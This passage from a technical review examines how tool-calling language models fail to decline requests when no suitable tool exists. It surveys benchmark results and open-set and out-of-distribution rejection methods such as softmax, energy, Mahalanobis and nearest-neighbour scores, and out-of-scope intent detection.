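
Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SABEval's training cases reduced wrong calls further, to between 1.4% and 4.4%. The main advantage of rescaling is that it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and tests an explanation of the bias. But it requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a closed model through an API can't apply it.

### Beyond one tool and one message

SABEval gives a model one tool and one message. A real assistant usually sees several tools and may be partway through a long conversation. Extra tools might help, because a model that sees both `transfer_funds` and `get_balance` can compare them, or they might hurt by offering more parameters that match the request. The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, so we can't assume its error rates hold for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The tests of larger models described earlier didn't vary how well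 the request fitted the remaining tools' parameters.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ToolMATH*, offer some evidence on larger models with several tools. They turned the steps of worked solutions to maths problems into small programs that a model can call. In one condition, the model sees the right tools for a problem plus five from other problems in the same area of maths. In another, it sees only the five others. The share of problems on which each model called at least one tool was:

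| Model | Right tools and five others | Five others only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6 | 67.8% | 15.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 18.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 69.0% |

Claude's tool-call rate fell by more than three-quarters when the right tools weren't available, so its calls depended on whether it had a suitable tool. Llama called tools slightly more often without the right ones, and its accuracy dropped from 14.6% to 8.1%. GPT-5 hardly used tools in either condition.

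These figures can't be used as abstention rates. The larger models can solve nearly all the problems without tools, so they lost nothing by making no call, whereas a model can't refund $40 without a tool. Calling one of the five other tools isn't always a mistake either, because a maths problem can be solved in several ways. Choi and colleagues even give credit for success without the intended tools, which they call adaptability. Rewarding this is reasonable for algebra but would be dangerous in a payments assistant.

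### Is the right tool missing or overlooked?

A model that calls `transfer_funds` for a refund should have called `issue_refund` if that tool was available and working, or declined if the registry had no refund tool. Both errors look the same in a log that records only the call.

Overlooking the right tool and failing to notice that it's missing may need different fixes. Better ranking would help the model find `issue_refund` when it's available, but wouldn't help it notice when the tool is missing. An instruction to decline when nothing fits would help when the tool is missing, but could lead the model to refuse a refund request because it overlooked `issue_refund`.

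SABEval tests only cases where the right tool is missing, while many other studies test only cases where the model overlooks an available one. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), for example, sorts wrong choices by type and excludes questions for which no tool is suitable. One type is functional confusion, as when a model asked to send an email calls `send_sms`. A model might make the same call if the email tool were missing, but here it was available. Confusing two tools and failing to notice that the right one is missing might have the same cause, but these studies don't test whether they do.

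*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), which uses a registry of 100 artificial tools, counts a tool as a wrong choice if it doesn't suit the task or if the model isn't ready to use it yet. For example, when the user wants to change an existing event, `create_event` is wrong, and so is `update_event` if the model doesn't yet know which event to change. Declining in the second case would be a mistake, because the model could look up the event and then use `update_event`.

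### Overlapping names and descriptions

Large registries contain many tools that models could confuse. *Cartograph* (2026) measured how similar the descriptions of 374 tools were and found 49 confusable clusters, containing 136 tools (36%). One server had given all 29 of its tools the same placeholder description, and excluding those tools lowers the share to 31%. The study rated only 12 of the 49 clusters as more than low risk. More than 90% of the clusters contained tools from only one server, where tools naturally share a vocabulary, as `transfer_funds` and `issue_refund` would.

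Models may also face tools with similar names. *JTPRO* (2026) found that 109 of 500 tools belonged to groups whose names start the same way, such as with `get_user_`, and describes these groups as a common source of wrong choices. Its method rewrites tool descriptions to make them more distinct. The largest drop in similarity between descriptions was from 0.67 to 0.50, for two tools whose names begin with `get_ip_`, and the fifth-largest drop was only 0.016. Some tools may do such similar things that no accurate description would make them look very different.

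Adding tools can therefore make selection worse. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) expanded a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 and found that accuracy didn't consistently improve and sometimes fell. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, which can push the right tool out of the search results or interfere with the model's choice when both appear.

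The clearest evidence on what attracts a model comes from tools that are equally good. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled 10 groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests for each group. An unbiased model would pick each tool a fifth of the time. They measured the departure from this as

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

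where $K$ is the number of tools and $P_i$ is the share of requests for which the model picked tool $i$. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to change to make the distribution even. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 across seven models, so at least a quarter of their choices would have had to change.

The best predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its description matched the request, and editing descriptions reliably changed the models' choices. The editing experiments are the stronger evidence because the statistical analysis covered only 50 tools per model. A tool's position in the list also mattered, especially when there was no clear favourite. In those cases, some models strongly favoured tools near the top.

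Every tool in this experiment could do the job, so a biased choice did the user little harm and declining would have been wrong. The results still suggest a risk for the refund request. If a developer describes `transfer_funds` as a way to "send money back to a customer", the description matches the request more closely, but the tool still can't reverse a charge. Adding "does not refund or reverse charges" would give the model a direct reason to decline, though this experiment didn't test such descriptions.

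### Tools the model knows from training

A model may also prefer a tool because it has used it before. *WeaveAgent* (Pang, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a 2-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions about very detailed aerial and satellite images, either directly or by calling a tool. Its training included 870 example tool calls, each to one of two tools: `skysense_detection`, which finds objects, and `referring_expression_segmentation`, which outlines them. The test added a third tool, `sm3det_oriented_detection`, which also finds objects. The model could see the new tool's definition but had not encountered the tool in training.

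The third tool was the correct choice for 62 requests, but the model never chose it at any of the three training stages Pang tested. At one stage, the model called the familiar detector for 48 of these 62 requests, called the outlining tool for three, and made no call for the other 11. On the 338 requests that needed a familiar tool, it chose correctly 323 times (about 96%).

Pang's conclusion that registering a tool makes it visible to a model but not usable is too strong as a general rule. The model had seen only two tool names in training, so it could do very well by learning when to write each one, without reading the list. A model trained on hundreds of tools can't rely on that shortcut so easily. The result also comes from a single training run of a very small model.

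Training may not have taken away an ability the model once had. Before training, and with a different calling format, the model named the right tool in only 12% of the requests that needed one. The familiar detector might also have handled some of the 62 requests, since both tools find objects. Pang marked calls to it wrong because they didn't match the expected tool, and didn't check whether they would have worked.

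Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a milder preference for similar tools in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fixed examples of successful tool use, then gave it 330 tasks that each needed both tools similar to those in training and tools that were not. The model called the similar ones more often. A version that had learned to try tools out before starting the task used both kinds almost equally often. Gao and colleagues warn that trying out tools that change data could be unsafe. A tool like `transfer_funds` would carry this risk, while a weather lookup would not.

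Neither study shows that familiarity alone caused the preference, because familiar tools may also have clearer names or easier parameters. To test exposure more directly, Blankenstein and colleagues continued pre-training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) filled with the definition of a single tool. The model then chose that tool more often, but the extra exposure explained only part of its preferences.

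Familiarity can also lead a model to invent a tool name. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* describes models that write a plausible name from their pre-training instead of the name in the registry. If a company calls its refund tool `reverse_charge`, a model might write `issue_refund`, and the call would fail even though the right tool was available. The paper proposes adapting the tool definitions to the model.

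Models may be less likely to invent a tool when a similar one is available. Liu, Lin and colleagues read the full outputs for SABEval's basic version and found no invented tools, so all the wrong calls were substitutions. Ross and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1 8B, from which ToolACE and Watt-Tool were fine-tuned, often made up a tool when it was given a question but no tools. The fine-tuning and the prompts differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a lack of invented tools in a developer's logs doesn't show that the model detects when a tool is missing.

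## How can a classifier recognise an input from none of its known classes?

A tool selector works like a classifier in which each tool is a class containing the requests it can fulfil. "Send $40 to Sam" belongs to the `transfer_funds` class, but the refund request belongs to no class. Researchers in image recognition have studied such inputs since at least 2013. Most of their methods compute a rejection score, either from the classifier's outputs or from the distance to known examples. These scores detect many unknown inputs that are very different from the known classes, but miss a large share of those that resemble a known class, such as the refund request.

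### Why known classes spread into empty space

A classifier learns a boundary between the classes in its training data, and that boundary also divides all the space beyond the data. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, give the example of a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs. It represents each image as a point and draws a flat plane between the classes. It labels every point on the dog side a dog, however far the point lies from any dog in the training data, so it also labels a raccoon on that side a dog. Support vector machines, the classifiers they studied, place the plane to leave the widest possible gap between known classes. This reduces errors close to the plane but leaves the region on each side unbounded.

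They call the space far from known examples open space, and the danger of giving it a known label open space risk. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. One way to define the risk is

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the open space and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and the known examples of the class. The result is the share of the recognised region that lies in open space.

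Suppose each input is a single number, the known examples lie between 1 and 3, and open space begins at 4. A classifier that accepts everything above 0 has a risk of 60% if we look as far as 10, because 6 of the 10 units it accepts are open space. If we look as far as 100, the risk is 96%. A classifier that accepts only values between 0 and 5 has a risk of 20% however far past 5 we look.

A classifier could keep this risk low by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues also count its errors on the training data, $R_{\mathcal{E}}$. They define open-set recognition as finding the function $f$ that minimises $R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$, where $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of the training errors. Their method adds a second plane on the far side of the known examples, which limits the dog region to the space between the two planes.

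The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance or in what space. For images, comparing pixels works badly, so later methods compare the values that a neural network computes from them. The choice matters just as much for requests. "Refund my $40" and "Send $40 to Sam" may be close in a space that represents topic but far apart in one that represents what the customer wants done.

### Probabilities that must add up to one

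A neural classifier gives each known class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $v_1, \dots, v_N$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{v_i}}$$

The sum covers only the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to one and leave nothing for "none of these".

If the payments company adds a third tool, `freeze_card`, the selector might give "Send $40 to Sam" the logits 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and "Crop this photo" the logits -3.0, -4.5 and -4.9 (invented numbers). For the transfer, the exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to 10.14, so the top probability is 7.39 divided by 10.14, or 0.73. For the photo, they are 0.0498, 0.0111 and 0.0074, which add up to 0.0683, and the top probability is again 0.73. Softmax keeps the differences between logits, which are the same for both requests, and discards their overall level.

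The energy score keeps that level. It is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which is -2.32 for the transfer and 2.68 for the photo. Lower energy means a more familiar input, so a threshold at 0 would accept the transfer and reject the photo. It might also accept the refund request, which resembles a transfer closely enough that its logits could be as high as those of "Send $40 to Sam".

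### How to measure a rejection score

A rejection score is useful if it separates known inputs from unknown ones. The most common measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the AUROC is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. For example, if three known requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the known request scores higher in five of the six pairs. The AUROC is therefore 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

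The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. Many papers therefore report the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), which is the share of unknown inputs the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. For a tool selector, FPR95 would be the rate of wrong calls when the over-refusal rate is 5%.

Other papers define FPR95 differently. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) sets the threshold so that the system catches 95% of unknown inputs, and reports the share of known inputs that the system wrongly rejects. For a tool selector, this share would be the over-refusal rate. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same definition.

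A small difference in AUROC can accompany a large difference in FPR95. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared energy with the top softmax probability on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Using energy raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, but it reduced FPR95, the share of unknowns accepted, from 51% to 33%.

Neither measure depends on how common unknown inputs are. With the earlier mix of 50 out-of-registry requests in every 1,000, a selector with an FPR95 of 33% would let through about 17 of them and needlessly refuse about 48 of the other 950. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on how common unknown inputs are, because precision here is the share of rejected inputs that are really unknown. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the top softmax probability with one unknown input for every five known ones, a CIFAR-10 classifier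 scored 89% on AUROC but only 59% on this measure.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest rejection score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_j p_j$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It needs no extra training or data, and it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to beat.

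The main weakness of using the top probability to detect unknown inputs is that a classifier can give nonsense a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities. A developer therefore can't read 0.91 as a 91% chance that an input is known, and has to set the threshold from scores on real inputs.

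Maximum logit uses the largest raw score, $\max_j v_j$, instead. In the invented example, it gives 2.0 for the transfer and -3.0 for the photo, so it separates the two requests that softmax scores equally. It considers only the best class, whereas energy combines all of them:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{v_i / T}$$

Liu and colleagues recommend setting the temperature $T$ to 1, which leaves nothing to tune. The system accepts an input if $-E(x)$ is above the threshold. They also show how energy relates to softmax:

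$$\log \max_j p_j = E(x) + \max_j v_j$$

The sum of the energy and the maximum logit is -2.32 + 2.0 = -0.32 for the transfer and 2.68 - 3.0 = -0.32 for the photo. Known inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between known and unknown inputs. In one real pair, a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

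Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of known inputs, so that energy reflects how common an input is in the training data. But the training loss alone doesn't determine the level of the energy. Adding 5 to every logit of a training example lowers its energy by 5 but leaves its softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The method thus depends on known inputs getting larger logits in practice. They often do, but energy had a lower AUROC than softmax on two of the six sets of unknown images (textures and house numbers).

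Detecting unfamiliar inputs by directly estimating how likely they are can fail badly. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a model that learns the probability of whole images, on CIFAR-10. It gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images so often that its AUROC was 16%, far worse than guessing.

### Scores from the distance to known examples

A network's later layers turn each input into a list of numbers, or features, in which similar inputs usually end up close together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which describes how widely features vary in each direction around their class means. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

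$$M(x) = \max_c \, -\left(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\right)^{\top} \hat\Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector of the input. Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where known inputs vary a lot.

When a CIFAR-10 classifier was tested with images of house numbers as the unknowns, this score detected 54.5% of them, compared with 32.5% for softmax, while accepting 95% of known images. Lee and colleagues raised the detection rate to 96.4% by combining scores from several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring it, but both additions require tuning.

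The method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, the multi-dimensional version of a bell curve. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on their own classifier's features and found that it didn't hold. They avoid it by storing the features of every training example. For a new input, they scale the features to length one, measure the distance to each stored example and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest, $r_k$. The system accepts the input if $r_k$ is below a threshold set to let through, for example, 95% of known inputs.

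With $k = 50$, a single odd training example can't make an unknown input look familiar. The method has to store examples and search them, although modern software can do the search in milliseconds. It also depends heavily on the features. Sun and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on a standard classifier's features until they scaled them.

OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, uses distance to create the missing "none of these" option. It works on the logits of all classes together, because a photograph of a hammerhead shark normally also raises the logits for other sharks and large fish. An unknown image may score high for "hammerhead" without that pattern. The method has four steps:

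1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances between those images and their average. This gives a function $F_j(d)$, the estimated probability that an image at distance $d$ is an outlier for class $j$.
3. For a new image, reduce the logits of the $\alpha$ highest-scoring classes and give the amount removed to a new "unknown" class, numbered 0.
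4. Apply softmax to all $N+1$ classes, and reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the top probability is too low.

If class $j$ has rank $r_j$ among the top $\alpha$, the adjustment is

$$\hat v_j = v_j\left(1 - \frac{\alpha - r_j}{\alpha} F_j(d_j)\right), \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_j \left(v_j - \hat v_j\right)$$

This follows the paper's description of the method rather than its printed formula, which has $1 - F_j$ in place of $F_j$ and would penalise images for being close to the class average. With $\alpha = 10$, if the top class has a logit of 8 and an outlier probability of 0.9, its logit drops to 1.52 and the other 6.48 goes to "unknown".

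Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk in logit space. They tested it on 50,000 known images, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, made to look meaningless to people but be classified confidently by a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Limiting this risk doesn't help with unknown inputs close to a known class, and Bendale and Boult say that OpenMax will probably not reject fine-grained variants of known classes. In tool selection, a refund is arguably such a variant of a transfer.

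### No score is best for every unknown

Sun and colleagues compared four of these scores on a single CIFAR-10 classifier, so that only the scoring rule differed. The first three columns give the share of unknown images accepted when the system accepted 95% of known ones:

| Score | House numbers | Photos of places | Average of five sets | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7% | 62.5% | 57.7% | 90.9% |
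| Energy | 54.4% | 42.8% | 38.0% | 93.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% | 86.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 28.0% | 47.8% | 29.2% | 94.6% |

Nearest-neighbour distance had the best averages, but Mahalanobis distance was much better on house numbers and energy was slightly better on places. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Mahalanobis distance tied with energy on average FPR95 but had the lowest AUROC. Sun and colleagues were testing their own method. The order also changes with the classifier. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Mahalanobis distance accepted 54% of unknowns and energy 74%.

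So a developer who doesn't know what the unknown inputs will look like can't pick the best score from a table like this. For an assistant, a sample of real requests that no tool could fulfil would be a better guide.

### Training with examples of unknowns

All of these scores can work on a classifier that has seen only known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues instead fine-tune the classifier with examples of other inputs, a method they call Outlier Exposure. The classifier learns to label known inputs correctly and to spread its probability evenly over all $k$ classes when it gets an outlier $x'$:

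$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j(x')\right]$$

In the payments example, the ideal output for "Crop this photo" would be one-third for each of the three tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers using varied images from the web as examples of outliers. When a CIFAR-10 classifier had to catch 95% of unknown inputs, this training cut the share of known inputs it wrongly rejected from 34.9% to 9.5%. For CIFAR-100, the share was still 38.5%, down from 62.7%. The test unknowns came from different datasets than the training outliers, so the classifier had learned to reject more than the kinds of outliers it was trained on.

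The choice of training outliers strongly affects how well the network detects new ones. When the researchers used known images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. A CIFAR-100 classifier's detection hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Text outliers worked much better after the researchers edited them to look more like the known data, because the network could no longer rely on superficial differences.

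Liu and colleagues adapted the method to energy by training the classifier to give known inputs low energy and outliers high energy. On CIFAR-10, their classifier accepted 3.3% of unknown inputs, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure.

A simpler idea is to add a "none of these" class and train the classifier to assign outliers to it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this worked less well than training the classifier to give outliers equal probabilities across the known classes. Bendale and Boult raise the more basic objection that nobody can collect examples of every unknown class.

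### Does a better classifier also reject better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that classifiers more accurate on known classes are usually better at rejecting unknown ones. Across three methods and the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that didn't. The comparison included very different kinds of network, and within a single family the correlation was almost perfect.

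They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training and more varied images. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose from 57.7% to 82.7%, slightly above that of a specialised open-set method given the same improvements. Switching to maximum logit added only 0.3 points. Earlier researchers may therefore have credited their rejection methods with gains that came from better training.

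Their explanation relies on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%, and more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated. But calibration on known classes doesn't directly measure how a classifier handles unknown ones, and a perfectly calibrated classifier could still give a raccoon a 99% probability of being a dog. Accuracy also can't be the full explanation, because the four scores in the table above differ widely even though they come from one classifier with one accuracy.

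For tool selection, the finding suggests that a model that is better at choosing between tools should also be better at declining. However, larger models did no better on SABEval, although those tests didn't measure how well each model chose between suitable tools.

### How well the scores cope with near unknowns

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how open a problem is, based on the number of classes:

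$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

With two registered tools and one missing tool, openness is $1 - \sqrt{4/5}$, or about 11%. It is the same whether the missing tool issues refunds or crops photos, even though refund requests are much harder to reject.

Vaze and colleagues found that unknown classes are harder to detect when they resemble the known ones, and that this resemblance matters far more than the number of unknown classes. On ImageNet, replacing unrelated unknown classes with similar ones lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6 points. They also trained a classifier on 100 bird species and tested it on others. When they used the maximum logit as the score, the AUROC was 88.3% for species that shared few visible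 features with the known ones and 79.3% for more similar species. An AUROC of 79.3% means that an unknown bird gets a higher score than a known one in about a fifth of random pairs.

Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to pull images of the same class together, which improved its features. At a fixed threshold, nearest-neighbour distance then accepted 11.1% of unknown images on the usual test sets but 38.8% of images from CIFAR-100, whose subjects are more similar. A version of Mahalanobis distance accepted 16.5% and 45.5%. Both methods did worse on four harder sets, but nearest-neighbour distance still accepted between 6 and 16 percentage points fewer unknowns than Mahalanobis distance.

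Text that resembles the training data can also be hard to recognise as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, then tested whether the probability of its top prediction could distinguish words in those articles from words in other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper articles.

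These experiments from 2016 to 2022 used models far smaller than today's language models, so their exact rates don't carry over. Near unknowns are probably still hard to detect, since the 2025 study of "adjacent" unknowns mentioned earlier found the same problem.

### What known examples can't teach

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study when a detector can learn to reject unknown inputs. They use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, in which a problem is learnable if enough training examples make a near-best result very likely. They prove a condition that any learnable version of the problem must meet, then show that several versions do not meet it and so are not learnable. They also point out that the assumptions behind these impossibility results do not hold in some real applications.

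One obstacle is that known and unknown inputs can overlap. If half of the customers who write "get my $40 back" want a transfer from savings and the other half want a refund, any detector given only those words will be wrong half the time, however much data it has. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) treats perfect detection as clearly impossible when there is overlap, and proves that detection can be unlearnable even when there is none.

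Many negative results are about uniform learnability, which requires one amount of training data to be enough for every case. The 2025 paper also reports that several of these results become positive under a weaker standard, where the amount needed can depend on the case.

Known examples alone can't determine whether a new input belongs to a known class. In the earlier example, where known inputs lie between 1 and 3, a new input of 3.5 could be an unusual member of the known class or a typical member of an unknown one, and the training examples fit both explanations. Every rejection score therefore relies on an assumption, for instance that unknown inputs lie further from the known examples or produce lower logits.

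A tool selector can use tool descriptions, which a detector trained only on example inputs lacks. For example, if `transfer_funds` is described as moving money between accounts, a model with knowledge of refunds can infer that the tool won't reverse a charge, even without examples of rejected refund requests. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because they concern what a detector can learn from examples.

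### When the list of tools changes every day

Image classifiers usually keep the same classes after training, but a developer can add a tool such as `issue_refund` to a registry in the morning and remove it in the afternoon, changing the right response to a refund request each time.

Outlier Exposure can cause problems when new tools are added. If the outliers included refund requests, the selector would have learned to assign them low confidence and might refuse them even after the company adds a refund tool. It would be safer to train on requests paired with a list of tools, so that the same request sometimes has a suitable tool and sometimes doesn't.

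Distance scores are easier to update. Lee and colleagues show how to add a class to their method without retraining the network, by computing the mean of the new examples and updating the shared covariance:

$$\hat\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{C}{C+1}\hat\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\hat\Sigma_{C+1}$$

Here $C$ is the number of existing classes and $\hat\Sigma_{C+1}$ is the covariance of the new one. Nearest-neighbour distance needs even less work, since the developer only adds or deletes stored examples. But both methods need example requests for the new tool, and there may be none on its first day. The covariance update is also risky with few examples. If the registry had two tools, five requests for a new tool would determine one third of the new covariance matrix.

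Scores based on logits can change when the tool list changes, even if the logits for existing tools stay the same. Suppose the registry grows from 3 tools to 300, and the logits for "Crop this photo" repeat the earlier pattern of -3.0, -4.5 and -4.9 a hundred times. No tool fits the request any better than before, but the sum of the exponentials is a hundred times larger, so the energy falls from 2.68 to -1.92 and the threshold at 0 would now accept the request.

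Maximum softmax probability can also make a system refuse requests it could fulfil. If the company adds a second transfer tool, "Send $40 to Sam" might get a logit of 2.0 for both. The top probability then falls from 0.73 to 0.42, and a system that declines below 0.5 would refuse the request. Maximum logit avoids both problems in these examples, though with more tools, one is more likely to get a high logit by accident.

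A developer should therefore recheck the threshold after each substantial change to the registry, using requests that the current tools can and can't fulfil. A classifier that compares requests with tool descriptions wouldn't need past requests to each new tool. A score based only on similarity would still be unreliable for the refund request, because the description of `transfer_funds` also mentions moving money.

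## Do these methods work on requests written in ordinary language?

Developers of voice and chat assistants faced the problem of missing functions years before language models could call tools. These assistants route each request to one of a fixed set of functions, called intents, and should reject a request that fits none of them. Researchers call this problem out-of-scope intent detection. Rejection methods from image recognition work well here when a request is unrelated to any supported function, but they still accept many unsupported requests that closely resemble a supported one, as the refund request does.

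### Intents and tools

An intent is a label for what the user wants, such as "balance" or "transfer". Choosing an intent is much like choosing a tool, and *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) notes that assistants now use intent detection to pick which tools to call.

A tool selector differs from an intent classifier mainly in the information it has about each option. It usually has only each tool's definition, whereas an intent classifier usually learns from example requests. The list of tools can also change at any time, but a classifier's list of intents stays fixed until someone retrains it.

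Out-of-scope also differs slightly from out-of-registry. An intent classifier can't answer questions itself, so a general-knowledge question is out of scope if no intent covers it, but a language model could answer it without calling a tool.

### CLINC150

Most early datasets for intent detection had a label for every request, so they couldn't test rejection. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that could, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests for 150 intents in 10 domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests. One of the banking intents is "transfer", with examples such as "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking".

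Crowd workers wrote all the requests. Some of the out-of-scope requests were mistakes, written for a particular intent but matching none of them. Others came from prompts designed to produce out-of-scope requests, though only about 69% of the requests written for those prompts were out of scope. The out-of-scope requests read like the others and are often on similar topics, which makes the test harder than one with random text.

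Larson and colleagues tried adding a 151st class for out-of-scope requests, setting a threshold on the classifier's top probability, and training a separate classifier to filter requests first. None of these methods worked well. With the extra class, BERT, an early language model, put 96.9% of in-scope requests in the right class but caught only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. A threshold raised this to 52.3%. No system caught more than 66.0%, which the Rasa toolkit reached with additional out-of-scope training examples. Google's DialogFlow got 91.7% of in-scope requests right but missed 86% of out-of-scope ones, so a developer who tested only supported requests would not have noticed the problem.

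### One yes-or-no output per class

Softmax makes the known classes share a total probability of one. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, replace it with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that all of them can be "no". The method has four steps:

1. Train a network with one output per class. A sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-d_i})$, turns the raw score $d_i$ for class $i$ into a probability that doesn't depend on the other scores. Training examples of class $i$ count as "yes" for that output, and all other examples count as "no".
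2. For each class, collect the probabilities that the network gives to the class's own training examples. Treat them as the lower half of a bell curve centred on 1, mirror them to create the upper half, and calculate the standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
3. Set the class's threshold to $t_i = \max(0.5,\ 1 - 3\sigma_i)$.
4. Reject a new input if every probability is below its threshold. Otherwise, choose the class with the highest probability.

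Suppose three training requests for `transfer_funds` get probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. The standard deviation is about 0.066, so the threshold is 0.80. In the earlier example, softmax scored "Send $40 to Sam" and "Crop this photo" equally. With the same raw scores, "Send $40 to Sam" now gets 0.88 for `transfer_funds` and passes. "Crop this photo" gets 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01 for the three tools, so the system rejects it.

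Shu and colleagues tested DOC on longer documents. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over the known classes and one "reject" class. After training on 5 of 20 newsgroup topics, DOC scored 82.3% and OpenMax 35.7%. OpenMax ran with default settings, which may have lowered its score. DOC still scored 75.9% with a threshold of 0.5 for every class, so most of the gain came from the separate outputs.

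However, the "no" examples come only from other known classes. A network trained on transfers and balance lookups could learn that any request that mentions an amount of money is a transfer, because that rule might separate its training examples perfectly. It would then classify the refund request as a transfer.

### A sphere around each intent

Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, give each intent a limited region of its own. They train BERT to classify the known intents, then use it to turn each request into a feature vector $z$. The centre $c_k$ of intent $k$ is the average of its training vectors. The method then learns a radius $\Delta_k$ for each intent by minimising a loss that we can write as

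$$\mathcal{L}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\, \lVert z_i - c_{y_i} \rVert - \Delta_{y_i} \Big|$$

where $y_i$ is the intent of training example $i$. An example outside its sphere pushes the radius up, and one inside pushes it down. The system rejects a new request that lies outside every sphere, and otherwise chooses the intent with the nearest centre. It needs no out-of-scope examples.

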